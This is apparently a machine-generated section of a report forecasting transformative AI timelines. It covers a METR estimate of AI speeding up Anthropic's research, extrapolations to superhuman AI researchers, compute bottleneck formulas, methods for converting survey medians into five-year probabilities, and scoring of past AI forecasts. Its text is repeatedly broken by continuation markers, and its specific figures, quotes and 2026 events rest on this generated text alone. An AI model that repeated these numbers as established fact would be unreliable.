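In the coding stage, AI takes over more and more programming until it becomes an "Automated Coder", which means a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The original version of the model used METR's time horizons to estimate how capable an AI must be to reach this level. Faster coding lets researchers run more experiments, but only as many as their computing power allows.

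In the next stage, AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it can speed up progress even when computing power is scarce. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

After that, automated AI researchers improve their successors with little human help. If their ability grows faster than the difficulty of making new discoveries, progress accelerates towards Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and then beyond it.

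METR's estimate didn't fit the model. Even the most aggressive version of the forecasts that Lifland and colleagues had published less than three months earlier gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7 times by November 2026. At a 1.7-fold pace, reality was also about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In their update of 10 November, they all forecast that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development.

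The update combines several simple calculations with a revised use of the full model.

| Method | What it assumes | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research judgement | AI's judgement keeps improving at the recent, faster rate, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertain inputs |
| Labour speed-up | Employees' self-reported productivity gains keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
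| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation keeps changing as it has recently | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per index point | Each point on the capabilities index adds more to research speed than the last | December 2027, or July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software alone can sustain the acceleration, without extra chips | Some time in 2027, with superintelligence in about a year |
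| Full model, keeping only futures that match METR's estimate | The existing model is right, and AI sped up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Benjamin Todd, whose calculation Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also extrapolated Anthropic's automation levels. He projected that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. OpenAI's stated goal is to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

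The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems. Nearly all start from Anthropic's data, and several depend on METR's estimate or on the self-reports that METR distrusts. If Anthropic's recent acceleration is mostly a delayed benefit of reasoning training, most of the dates will be too early for the same reason. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the labour calculation may be too optimistic because it relies on self-reports, and too pessimistic because it assumes exponential growth when actual growth may be faster.

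The full model's February date needs particular caution. Lifland and colleagues obtained it by discarding all simulated futures in which AI's contribution didn't match METR's estimate. This makes sense if the model is right and the real world has followed one of its less likely paths. But a surprise this large also suggests that the model may be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster was 80% confident in the model beforehand, and that the alternatives gave a 20% chance of a 1.7-fold pace. After seeing that pace, the forecaster should be at most 44% confident in the model, because 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 for the model, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the alternatives, and 0.032 is 44% of the total.

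The update considers several explanations for the model's failure but doesn't settle on one. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up to have been 1.2 times in May, the filtered model gave later dates, because that requirement implied slower growth than in most of the futures that matched the November figure.

### From 1.7 times to ten times

The figures for May and November are enough for a rough projection. A pace of 1 means no speed-up, so the quantity to extrapolate is the part above 1. It grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, a factor of 3.5. A tenfold pace requires it to reach 9. If it keeps growing by the same factor, then

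months = 6 × ln(9 ÷ 0.7) / ln(0.7 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 12

So AI research reaches a tenfold pace in about a year, in late 2027. The monthly progress until then adds up to what would have taken about 4.3 years at the old rate.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. If the speed-up in May was 1.4 times, the part above 1 grew only from 0.4 to 0.7, and a tenfold pace is about 27 months away. The table adds two other variations.

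| May 2026 | November 2026 | How the speed-up grows | Tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 3.5-fold every six months | 12 months: late 2027 |
| 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 1.75-fold every six months | 27 months: early 2029 |
| 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.5-fold every six months | 50 months: early 2031 |
| 1.2 times | 1.7 times | By 0.5 every six months | 100 months: early 2035 |

Two data points can't show whether growth is exponential. The last row uses the same data as the first, but with the same amount added every six months, which moves the date from 2027 to 2035. Also, nobody measured the May figure as carefully as METR measured the November one. A forecaster should therefore treat "within a year" as the result of one reasonable assumption, not as something METR found.

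But the loop can matter without a tenfold pace. If the pace stayed at 1.7 until December 2031, the five years would bring as much progress as 8.5 years at the old rate. If it rose steadily as in the last row, the figure would be about 21 years. In that case, someone who thinks that AGI is 15 years away at the old rate would expect it within the five years, even without an explosion.

### What could hold the loop back

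Many economists and AI researchers expect computing power to limit the speed-up. An AI company can run thousands of copies of an AI that does research, but each promising idea still has to be tested on scarce chips, which the company also needs for training models and serving customers. In this view, adding researchers eventually achieves little because they have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

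How soon that happens depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Cotra's square-root formula allows a good deal of substitution. With ten times the labour and no extra experiment computing power, algorithmic progress speeds up 3.2 times, and with 100 times the labour it speeds up tenfold. A stricter formula, with equal weight on each input, is

progress = 1 / (0.5/labour + 0.5/computing power)

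With this formula, ten times the labour gives a 1.8-fold speed-up, and unlimited labour gives a 2-fold speed-up. If the formula is right, the feedback loop stalls almost immediately, however capable the AI becomes.

METR's estimate lets us compare the two. A doubled overall pace means that algorithmic progress sped up 2.5 to 3 times, more than the stricter formula allows. An AI-driven pace of 1.7 implies 2.05 to 2.4 times, slightly over the limit, while a pace of 1.2 implies 1.3 to 1.4 times, well under it. So the dispute over whether Anthropic's speed-up is real also matters for whether it can continue. METR's number gives some reason to doubt the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, which the lower number does not. A looser limit of five times instead of two would be consistent with either number.

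Experiments also differ in value. A researcher who can predict which ideas will fail needs to run fewer experiments, which is why the AI Futures Model puts so much weight on research judgement. One Anthropic employee told METR that people find promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Testing many ideas finds good ones but also uses computing power on the ones that fail, so it speeds up a company with spare chips more than one that is short of them.

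AI's judgement is harder to measure than its coding, but models showed weak judgement in Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work. METR also concluded, according to McCandlish, that AI still needs people's help to make the most important contributions to model training. But in the median future that matches METR's estimate, the AI Futures Model puts AI's research judgement in September 2026 at the level of a median human researcher. If Epoch AI's results are typical of AI research too, that level is too high and the February date is too early. Good judgement may be easier to train in AI research, because a small training run can show within hours whether an idea works, and developers can train models on such results. However, results from small runs don't always hold in large ones, and mistakes about a research programme may take months to show up.

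Even with good judgement and plenty of chips, discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Suppose that each doubling of AI's efficiency makes its research 1.5 times as productive and the next doubling 1.3 times as hard to achieve. Each doubling then takes 1.3/1.5, or 87%, as long as the one before, and ten doublings take only 5.7 times as long as the first. If the two numbers are reversed, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and ten take 20.7 times as long as the first. AI still speeds up research in the second case, but not enough to stop progress from slowing. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and a small error in either number is enough to change an estimate from one case to the other.

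Training also takes time, and a model can't help build its successor until its own training ends. This hasn't slowed Anthropic much so far. According to The Indian Express, METR found that the company completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October.

METR looked for limits in algorithms, data, and computation for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR isn't confident in the finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding covers only the first year of a five-year window, so it supports a forecast of SAR in 2027 much better than one in which the loop builds slowly and has to keep going until 2031.

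## Using surveys and forecasting panels

Few people can assess how good an AI's research judgement is or how soon a company will run short of chips, so most readers rely partly on other people's forecasts. Surveys and panels collect many of these forecasts, but their organisers rarely ask for the probability of transformative AI by December 2031. They ask about a related event, publish only a median date, or pool answers from people who understood the question differently. The reader has to convert the published figures into a five-year probability and then decide how much the respondents know.

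### From published dates to a five-year probability

Suppose a group gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2041. To find its probability for 2031, the reader has to fill in the curve between the two dates, and the simplest way is to assume a constant hazard rate. If S₁ is the chance of no AGI by year t₁ and S₂ is the chance of none by year t₂, the chance of none by a year t in between is

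S(t) = S₁ × (S₂ ÷ S₁)^((t − t₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁))

The probability that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2031 is 0.90 × (0.50 ÷ 0.90)^(5/15), or 0.74. The group's implied chance of AGI by then is therefore 26%, with a hazard rate of about 3.8% a year.

However, the 26% includes the 10% for arrival by the end of 2026. If AGI has not arrived by then, 16 of the remaining 90 percentage points fall within the five-year window, so the five-year probability is about 18%. Using 26% in a forecast made in December 2026 would overstate the group's view by almost half.

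Survey organisers often publish only a median date for AGI. If that date is n years after the survey and we assume a constant hazard rate, the five-year probability is 1 − 0.5^(5/n). This is 29% for a median ten years away, 16% for 20 years and 8% for 40. These figures are too high if the respondents think AGI is very unlikely at first and more likely later, and too low if they expect it either soon or not for a very long time.

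A median that assumes the event will happen this century must also be adjusted for the chance that it won't. In Wave 8 of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts gave an 80% chance that AGI comes before 2100. Assuming it does, their median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these conditional probabilities by 80% gives unconditional chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is about 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Quoting 2050 without the condition therefore makes AGI sound about seven years closer than these answers imply. Superforecasters, who have top records in scored forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a conditional median of 2047.

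The panel's earliest date is 2039, so readers who want a probability for 2031 have to extend the curve backward. A constant hazard rate that gives 20% by 2039 gives about 8% by December 2031. A hazard rate that starts at zero and rises steadily to give the same 20% gives about 3%. The panel's figure for 2050 is 40%, which falls between the 34% implied by the constant rate and the 53% implied by the rising one, so its five-year probability is probably between 3% and 8%.

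### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio reports the year by which the pooled answers gave this a 50% chance: 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. Between the first and last surveys, the wait until that year fell from 45 years to 18. The questions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) were nearly identical to those in the two earlier surveys, so new wording can't explain most of the change.

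The December 2024 results, which AI Impacts did not publish until September 2026, imply about an 18% chance by December 2031 if the hazard rate is constant. The much later date for all occupations, 2098, implies about 5%.

Survey answers also depend on whether the question asks for a date or a probability. AI Impacts gives half its respondents, chosen at random, a probability such as 50% and asks for a number of years. It gives the other half a number of years and asks for a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw 2023 answers and found that the two halves produced different curves. The curves would be roughly the same if people had fixed beliefs and reported them consistently. The last column of the table below is illustrative. It spreads the probability evenly between the dates and removes the part that fell before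 December 2026.

| What the researchers considered | What they had to give | Median answers, October 2023 | Chance by December 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Number of years | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 | 13% |
| All tasks | Probability | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20 | 5% |
| All occupations | Number of years | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 | 1% |
| All occupations | Probability | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20 | 0% |

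A single survey, with similar people answering in the same month, can support any estimate from 0% to 13%, depending on how the question is asked. The question format also affects answers about ordinary jobs. Among researchers asked for the probability that machines could replace shop assistants by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among those asked for the year when that probability would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

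Nobody has established whether asking for a year or asking for a probability gets closer to what researchers believe. People asked for a year may pick a round number that feels near, and those asked for the probability within ten years may give a low number to express general doubt. Anyone making their own forecast can answer both questions. Someone who says "50% by 2035" but gives only 20% when asked for the probability by 2035 hasn't settled on a view yet.

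How analysts combine the answers matters about as much. Grace and colleagues averaged the researchers' probabilities for each year, which gave a 10% chance of machines that can do all tasks by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Adamczewski reads 20% by 2031 off the same curve, which leaves about 13% for the present five-year window. His own version uses the median researcher instead of the average and merges the answers about tasks with those about occupations. That curve doesn't reach 20% until 2048, so its five-year probability is at most about 4%.

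Averages are higher than medians in the early years because a minority of researchers give very high probabilities. If five forecasters answered 1%, 1%, 2%, 20% and 60%, their average would be about 17% and their median 2%. The average is the right summary for someone who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be the one worth listening to. The median would stay at 2% however far the last two answers rose. Adamczewski chose the median mainly for convenience, with very low confidence that it is better. For a five-year probability, it seems safer to look at both, because most of the total may come from a minority of forecasters.

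The researchers also disagree widely, which a single pooled number doesn't show. Adamczewski calculated that a quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance of happening by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

### Who answers the researcher surveys

In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 15% replied. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tried to stop people with strong opinions from dominating the results by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress" in the invitation and paying respondents $50. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Only about a tenth of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so AI safety enthusiasts can't account for much of the result.

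Some bias remains. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond gave earlier dates than other respondents for when machines would master all tasks. A perfectly representative survey would therefore have given slightly earlier dates.

The December 2024 survey had a larger gap. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less and less in the places where AI Impacts finds people to invite. Most respondents know the field well but have never seen an unreleased model.

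### Panels, economists and AI safety leaders

The Wave 8 question most relevant to transformative AI, as distinct from AGI, used the Technological Richter Scale. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9, the level that includes agriculture, by 2040, and an 11% chance of reaching level 10. Their total for the two levels was 35%, compared with 31.5% for superforecasters. The same two hazard curves as before convert 35% by 2040 to between 5% and 14% by December 2031.

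The 35% is oddly high for a panel that gives AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. This is partly because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians. Experts may also think, as Karnofsky did, that AI could transform the world without outperforming strong professionals in every occupation. Forecasters shouldn't treat the panel's date for AGI as the earliest date it considers possible for transformative AI.

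Economists are more sceptical about AI's effects than about its capabilities. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely each of three scenarios was to best match AI in 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI helps with research and handles half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the "moderate" scenario, it handles nearly all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days. In the "rapid" scenario, it outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days. A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do, whether or not anyone had adopted it.

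*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) is the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. On average, the 69 economists surveyed gave the rapid scenario a 14% probability and the moderate one 47%. Their total for the two scenarios, 61%, was close to the totals for 52 AI experts (62%), 38 superforecasters (55%) and 401 members of the public (59%).

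The 14% is a probability, unlike the panel's 23% for its own rapid scenario, but it is the probability that "rapid" fits better than the other two descriptions. Judges might disagree about whether a world with superhuman programmers and clumsy robots counts as rapid or moderate. The deadline is also a year earlier than December 2031.

Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected US economic growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, with an 80% interval from 1% to 7%. That leaves about a 10% chance of growth above 7%. Multiplying this by the 14% probability of the rapid scenario gives a 1.4% chance that the scenario occurs and growth exceeds 7%. Growth of 7% would still be less than a quarter of the 30% a year that the economic definition of transformative AI requires. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different views of how highly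 capable AI would affect it, and much less from different views of how fast AI would improve, so better evidence about capability would resolve only the smaller part of the disagreement.

AI safety specialists are at the other extreme. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leading figures in the field asked attendees when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median answer from the 59 who agreed to share their responses was 2033. The 48 who also gave a year for a 25% chance had a median of 2030. If the probability is spread evenly from the end of 2030 to the end of 2033, and adjusted for the part of 2026 that has passed, the chance by December 2031 is about 30%, or about 38% if respondents meant the start of each year. Several added that robots would be the slow part and that they expected AI to be able to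 do computer-based jobs sooner.

The middle half of attendees' dates for a 50% chance of AGI ran only from 2031 to 2036. This agreement may partly reflect who attended, since the organisers chose whom to invite and people who think AGI is far off seldom work on preventing disasters from it. One attendee with different views complained that the guests came largely from one intellectual circle and that some had read widely shared memos before answering. The narrow range is therefore weak evidence that the dates are right, though the survey is good evidence of what that circle believes.

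Anyone can join Metaculus and forecast. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for its AGI milestones had shrunk from 50 years to five, counting from 2025. A median around 2030 puts more than half of the probability before December 2031. But an AI could pass Metaculus's tests and still fall well short of the other definitions in this report. The published figure also changes whenever users revise their forecasts, so it should be quoted with its date.

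Skilled general forecasters also disagree with one another, so a survey's result depends on which ones the organisers ask. By early 2024, Samotsvety, a small forecasting group that includes many superforecasters, had given earlier dates than both AI researchers and specialists in catastrophic risk. Superforecasters in larger studies, however, have tended to be more sceptical than the specialists.

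Newspapers often report the share of respondents who expect an event, which readers can mistake for the event's probability. In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, 66% of researchers said AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. If each of them gave it a 55% chance and everyone else gave it 30%, the average probability would be 46.5%. The actual average could be much higher or lower, because the survey didn't ask how confident respondents were. According to Playtech, 52.4% in the same survey thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have expected both a breakthrough and AGI within five years, or thought the breakthrough had already happened.

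### What respondents know and what they stand to gain

Employees of AI companies see results months before anyone else. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that internal results had made him more confident that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Outsiders couldn't examine those results. METR's assessment of Anthropic two months later also relied mostly on evidence that outsiders couldn't see. A survey that includes few company researchers will miss information like this.

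The same people gain if others believe them. Their companies raise money on the promise of very capable AI, and many employees own shares. In the investment newsletter article *How fast is AI going to develop?*, Klement (2026) suggests that AI experts in the study by Karger and colleagues forecast more growth than others partly because of "talking your own book", investors' term for promoting what one already owns. This explanation fits the group's 27 respondents from the AI industry better than its 25 from policy institutes. Some insiders raise the problem themselves. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged listeners to be suspicious because an AI laboratory pays her.

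Money can't be the whole explanation, since people who have left the companies, such as Kokotajlo, often make similar forecasts. But former employees who speak publicly are a selected group too. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that interviewed Phuong and 11 other current and former staff, says it found interviewees through its own contacts and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

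Outsiders also have incentives, though usually weaker ones. AI safety organisations attract more attention and donations when danger seems near. An academic economist risks little by forecasting ordinary growth and could look foolish by forecasting explosive growth. Superforecasters built their reputations on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody will score their forecasts for 2047 for two decades.

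A crude way to correct for insiders' optimism is to lengthen their timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months, AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while most other groups had expected progress to be slower than it was. Todd thinks readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. If a company leader expects AGI in two years, the same rule gives two to six years, or December 2028 to December 2032, and most of that range falls inside the five-year window. The rule comes from short forecasts, though, and if leaders are wrong about an ability that AI still lacks, AGI could take far more than three times as long as they expect.

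Insiders' knowledge also becomes less useful the further ahead they forecast. A company researcher knows what the next model can do and perhaps what the one after it is likely to do. This helps much more in forecasting 2027 than 2031, and it helps little in predicting how fast hospitals or governments will adopt AI. It therefore makes sense to trust insiders more about capabilities over the next year or two than about the economy at the end of the five years. When an insider's reason is an internal result, a reader can also ask whether anyone without shares in the company has seen it.

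### Answers from before November 2026

Every group in the table answered before METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. The last column uses the rough conversions above. For every group except the economists, it also assumes no arrival by December 2026.

| Group | When they answered | Event | Chance by December 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do all tasks (pooled answers) | About 13% |
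| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do all tasks | About 18% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do all occupations | About 5% |
| Economists | October 2025 to February 2026 | "Rapid" is the best description of AI in 2030 | 14% (by 2030) |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI can automate over 90% of roles | 30% to 38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April to May 2026 | AGI | 3% to 8% |
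| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April to May 2026 | Richter level 9 or 10 | 5% to 14% |

The Cybernews survey, which ran from 1 to 9 October, also came too early. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024 had not even seen METR's first chart of time horizons. Their 18% is a fair record of what they thought then, but it is a poor guide to what they would answer today.

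Some forecasters have since shortened their timelines considerably. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as writing that the intelligence explosion seems to be coming "in 2027 after all", and Cotra as writing that some evidence, taken at face value, points to extreme superintelligence within a year. It also quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, on the chance of a disaster within six months. The three are prominent, but their views are not independent. Mother Jones describes their field as a small world in which Cotra and Christiano, for instance, are married to each other. Even in that field, most people still thought the extreme dangers were more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

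Larger groups change their forecasts more slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Richter question in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, in Wave 8. The level that the average expert expected by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the panel gave a second answer within one level of their first. METR's November findings may well have moved the panel further, but the panel's past forecasts give no reason to think that the median expert now expects AGI in 2027.

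A panel's short-range answers can help show how stale its long-range answer has become. In Wave 8, the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. Superforecasters gave 2028 and the public gave 2037. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of METR's 27 hours, as in the earlier illustration, it is already about 5.4 hours and would pass eight in the first half of 2027 at either the fast or the slow doubling rate. Experts whose forecast was nearly four years too late would presumably want to revise their AGI date too. They might revise it by a different amount, because many of them may doubt that progress on software tasks is good evidence about other work.

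Conditional questions help more, because respondents state in advance how a piece of news would change their estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose only to 18% for a world in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. That condition hasn't been met, since the longest time horizon METR has measured is still well short of a work-month. The study also asked about a tripled pace of progress, which is more than METR found at Anthropic.

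Until the institute repeats its AGI question, nobody knows how much the panel's forecast has changed since May. A reader can reasonably raise the panel's figure from 3% to 8%, but recording the original figure and the adjustment separately makes it clear that only the original is the experts' opinion.

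## Checking past forecasts against results

Anyone who adjusts a panel's forecast needs to know how wrong similar forecasts have been, and in which direction. Several groups have compared predictions about AI with what happened. Most predictions of AI's abilities expected slower progress than occurred, while predictions of its effects on business and public opinion were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

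### Scoring rules and calibration

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score. For each question, take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average over all the questions:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that happens and 20% to one that doesn't scores (0.1² + 0.2²)/2, or 0.025. Giving the same two events 60% and 40% would score 0.16, and a forecaster who says 50% every time always scores 0.25.

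Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If your credence is 30%, your expected score is 0.21 if you say 30% and 0.25 if you say 10%.

The Brier score does little to separate small probabilities, though. When an event happens, a person who gave it 1% scores 0.98 and one who gave it 10% scores 0.81, although the second thought it ten times as likely. A logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them more clearly, at 4.6 and 2.3, and is infinite for anyone who gave the event 0%. The choice of score matters for transformative AI because some of the disagreement is between people who say 1% and those who say 10%.

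Checking calibration means grouping the forecasts by the probability given and counting how many of the events in each group happened. The table shows 100 made-up forecasts by one person.

| Probability given | Number of forecasts | Expected to happen | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 6 |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 12 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 13 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 31 | 40 |

At every level, more events happened than this person expected. No single row is strong evidence, since six out of 40 could easily be luck. But if the outcomes were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would see 40 or more events in total only about one time in 50. Calibration also doesn't measure how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who had said 40% to all 100 questions would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't have distinguished between them at all.

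None of this works directly on a five-year forecast of transformative AI, which will produce a single result. If transformative AI arrives, that result favours a 60% forecast over a 20% forecast by only 3 to 1, and if it doesn't, the result favours the 20% forecast by 2 to 1. Until the outcome is known, we can test the forecasts only on questions that resolve sooner, and these help only where the competing views predict different things. Suppose someone who expects AGI by 2030 gives a 60% chance that AI will pass some test next year, and someone who expects AGI in 2060 gives 50%. A pass would shift the odds between their views by a factor of just 1.2.

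### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Four of the 38 asked how soon AI would do well on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. The ratios were calculated for this report.

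| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal result at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

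Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters expected much slower progress than the specialists. The specialists may have done better partly because people tend to be optimistic about their own field. On climate technology, the specialists expected too much progress and missed by more than the superforecasters did. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

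Todd's October 2026 review, which found company leaders only slightly too optimistic, ranked the other groups similarly. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most, and AI experts somewhat less. One of Todd's own formal forecasts, made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel had been more pessimistic than Todd.

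Todd traces the error to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old and new trends. Todd had also misread how benchmark scores rise. On a typical S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can signal a large one soon after.

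The panel's median expert made a comparable mistake in a survey that closed in December 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that expert forecast scores of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on a difficult programming test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that 33% was five problems out of 15, so the jump looks more dramatic than it was.

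AI's progress in mathematics research surprised nearly everyone. Todd reports that in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. Each of those problems carries a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Assuming a constant hazard rate, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of a solution within 21 months of the survey.

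Later forecasts were barely better. The institute asked its panel, LEAP, about the same prizes in August and September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Assuming a constant hazard rate, that is roughly 6% for the first year. Todd, who was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, gave only 7% by December 2027, having expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas.

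A reviewer should grade the exact question asked, even when a result seems clear. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI to solve the problem independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. A solution that has been made public doesn't settle the question until a journal has accepted it.

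Any list of early surprises is also biased. An event in 2026 can show that a forecast of 2054 was too late, but nobody can show that the forecast was too early until 2054 has passed. Reviews written today will therefore find more long-range forecasts that were too late than too early, even if forecasters err equally in both directions. Armstrong and Sotala's collection of failed predictions had the opposite bias.

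Questions with a fixed deadline avoid this bias, and forecasters' record on them looks better. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to predict the values of several measures at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI scored the answers. Most respondents had found the survey through the site's newsletter or social media, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

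| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
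| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Some respondents had an advantage because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Still, this group correctly expected rapid progress, which suggests that other forecasters underestimated it because they distrusted the trend, not because benchmarks are very hard to forecast a year ahead.

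The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but the weapons forecast is informative because many people had doubted that models could give useful help to non-experts.

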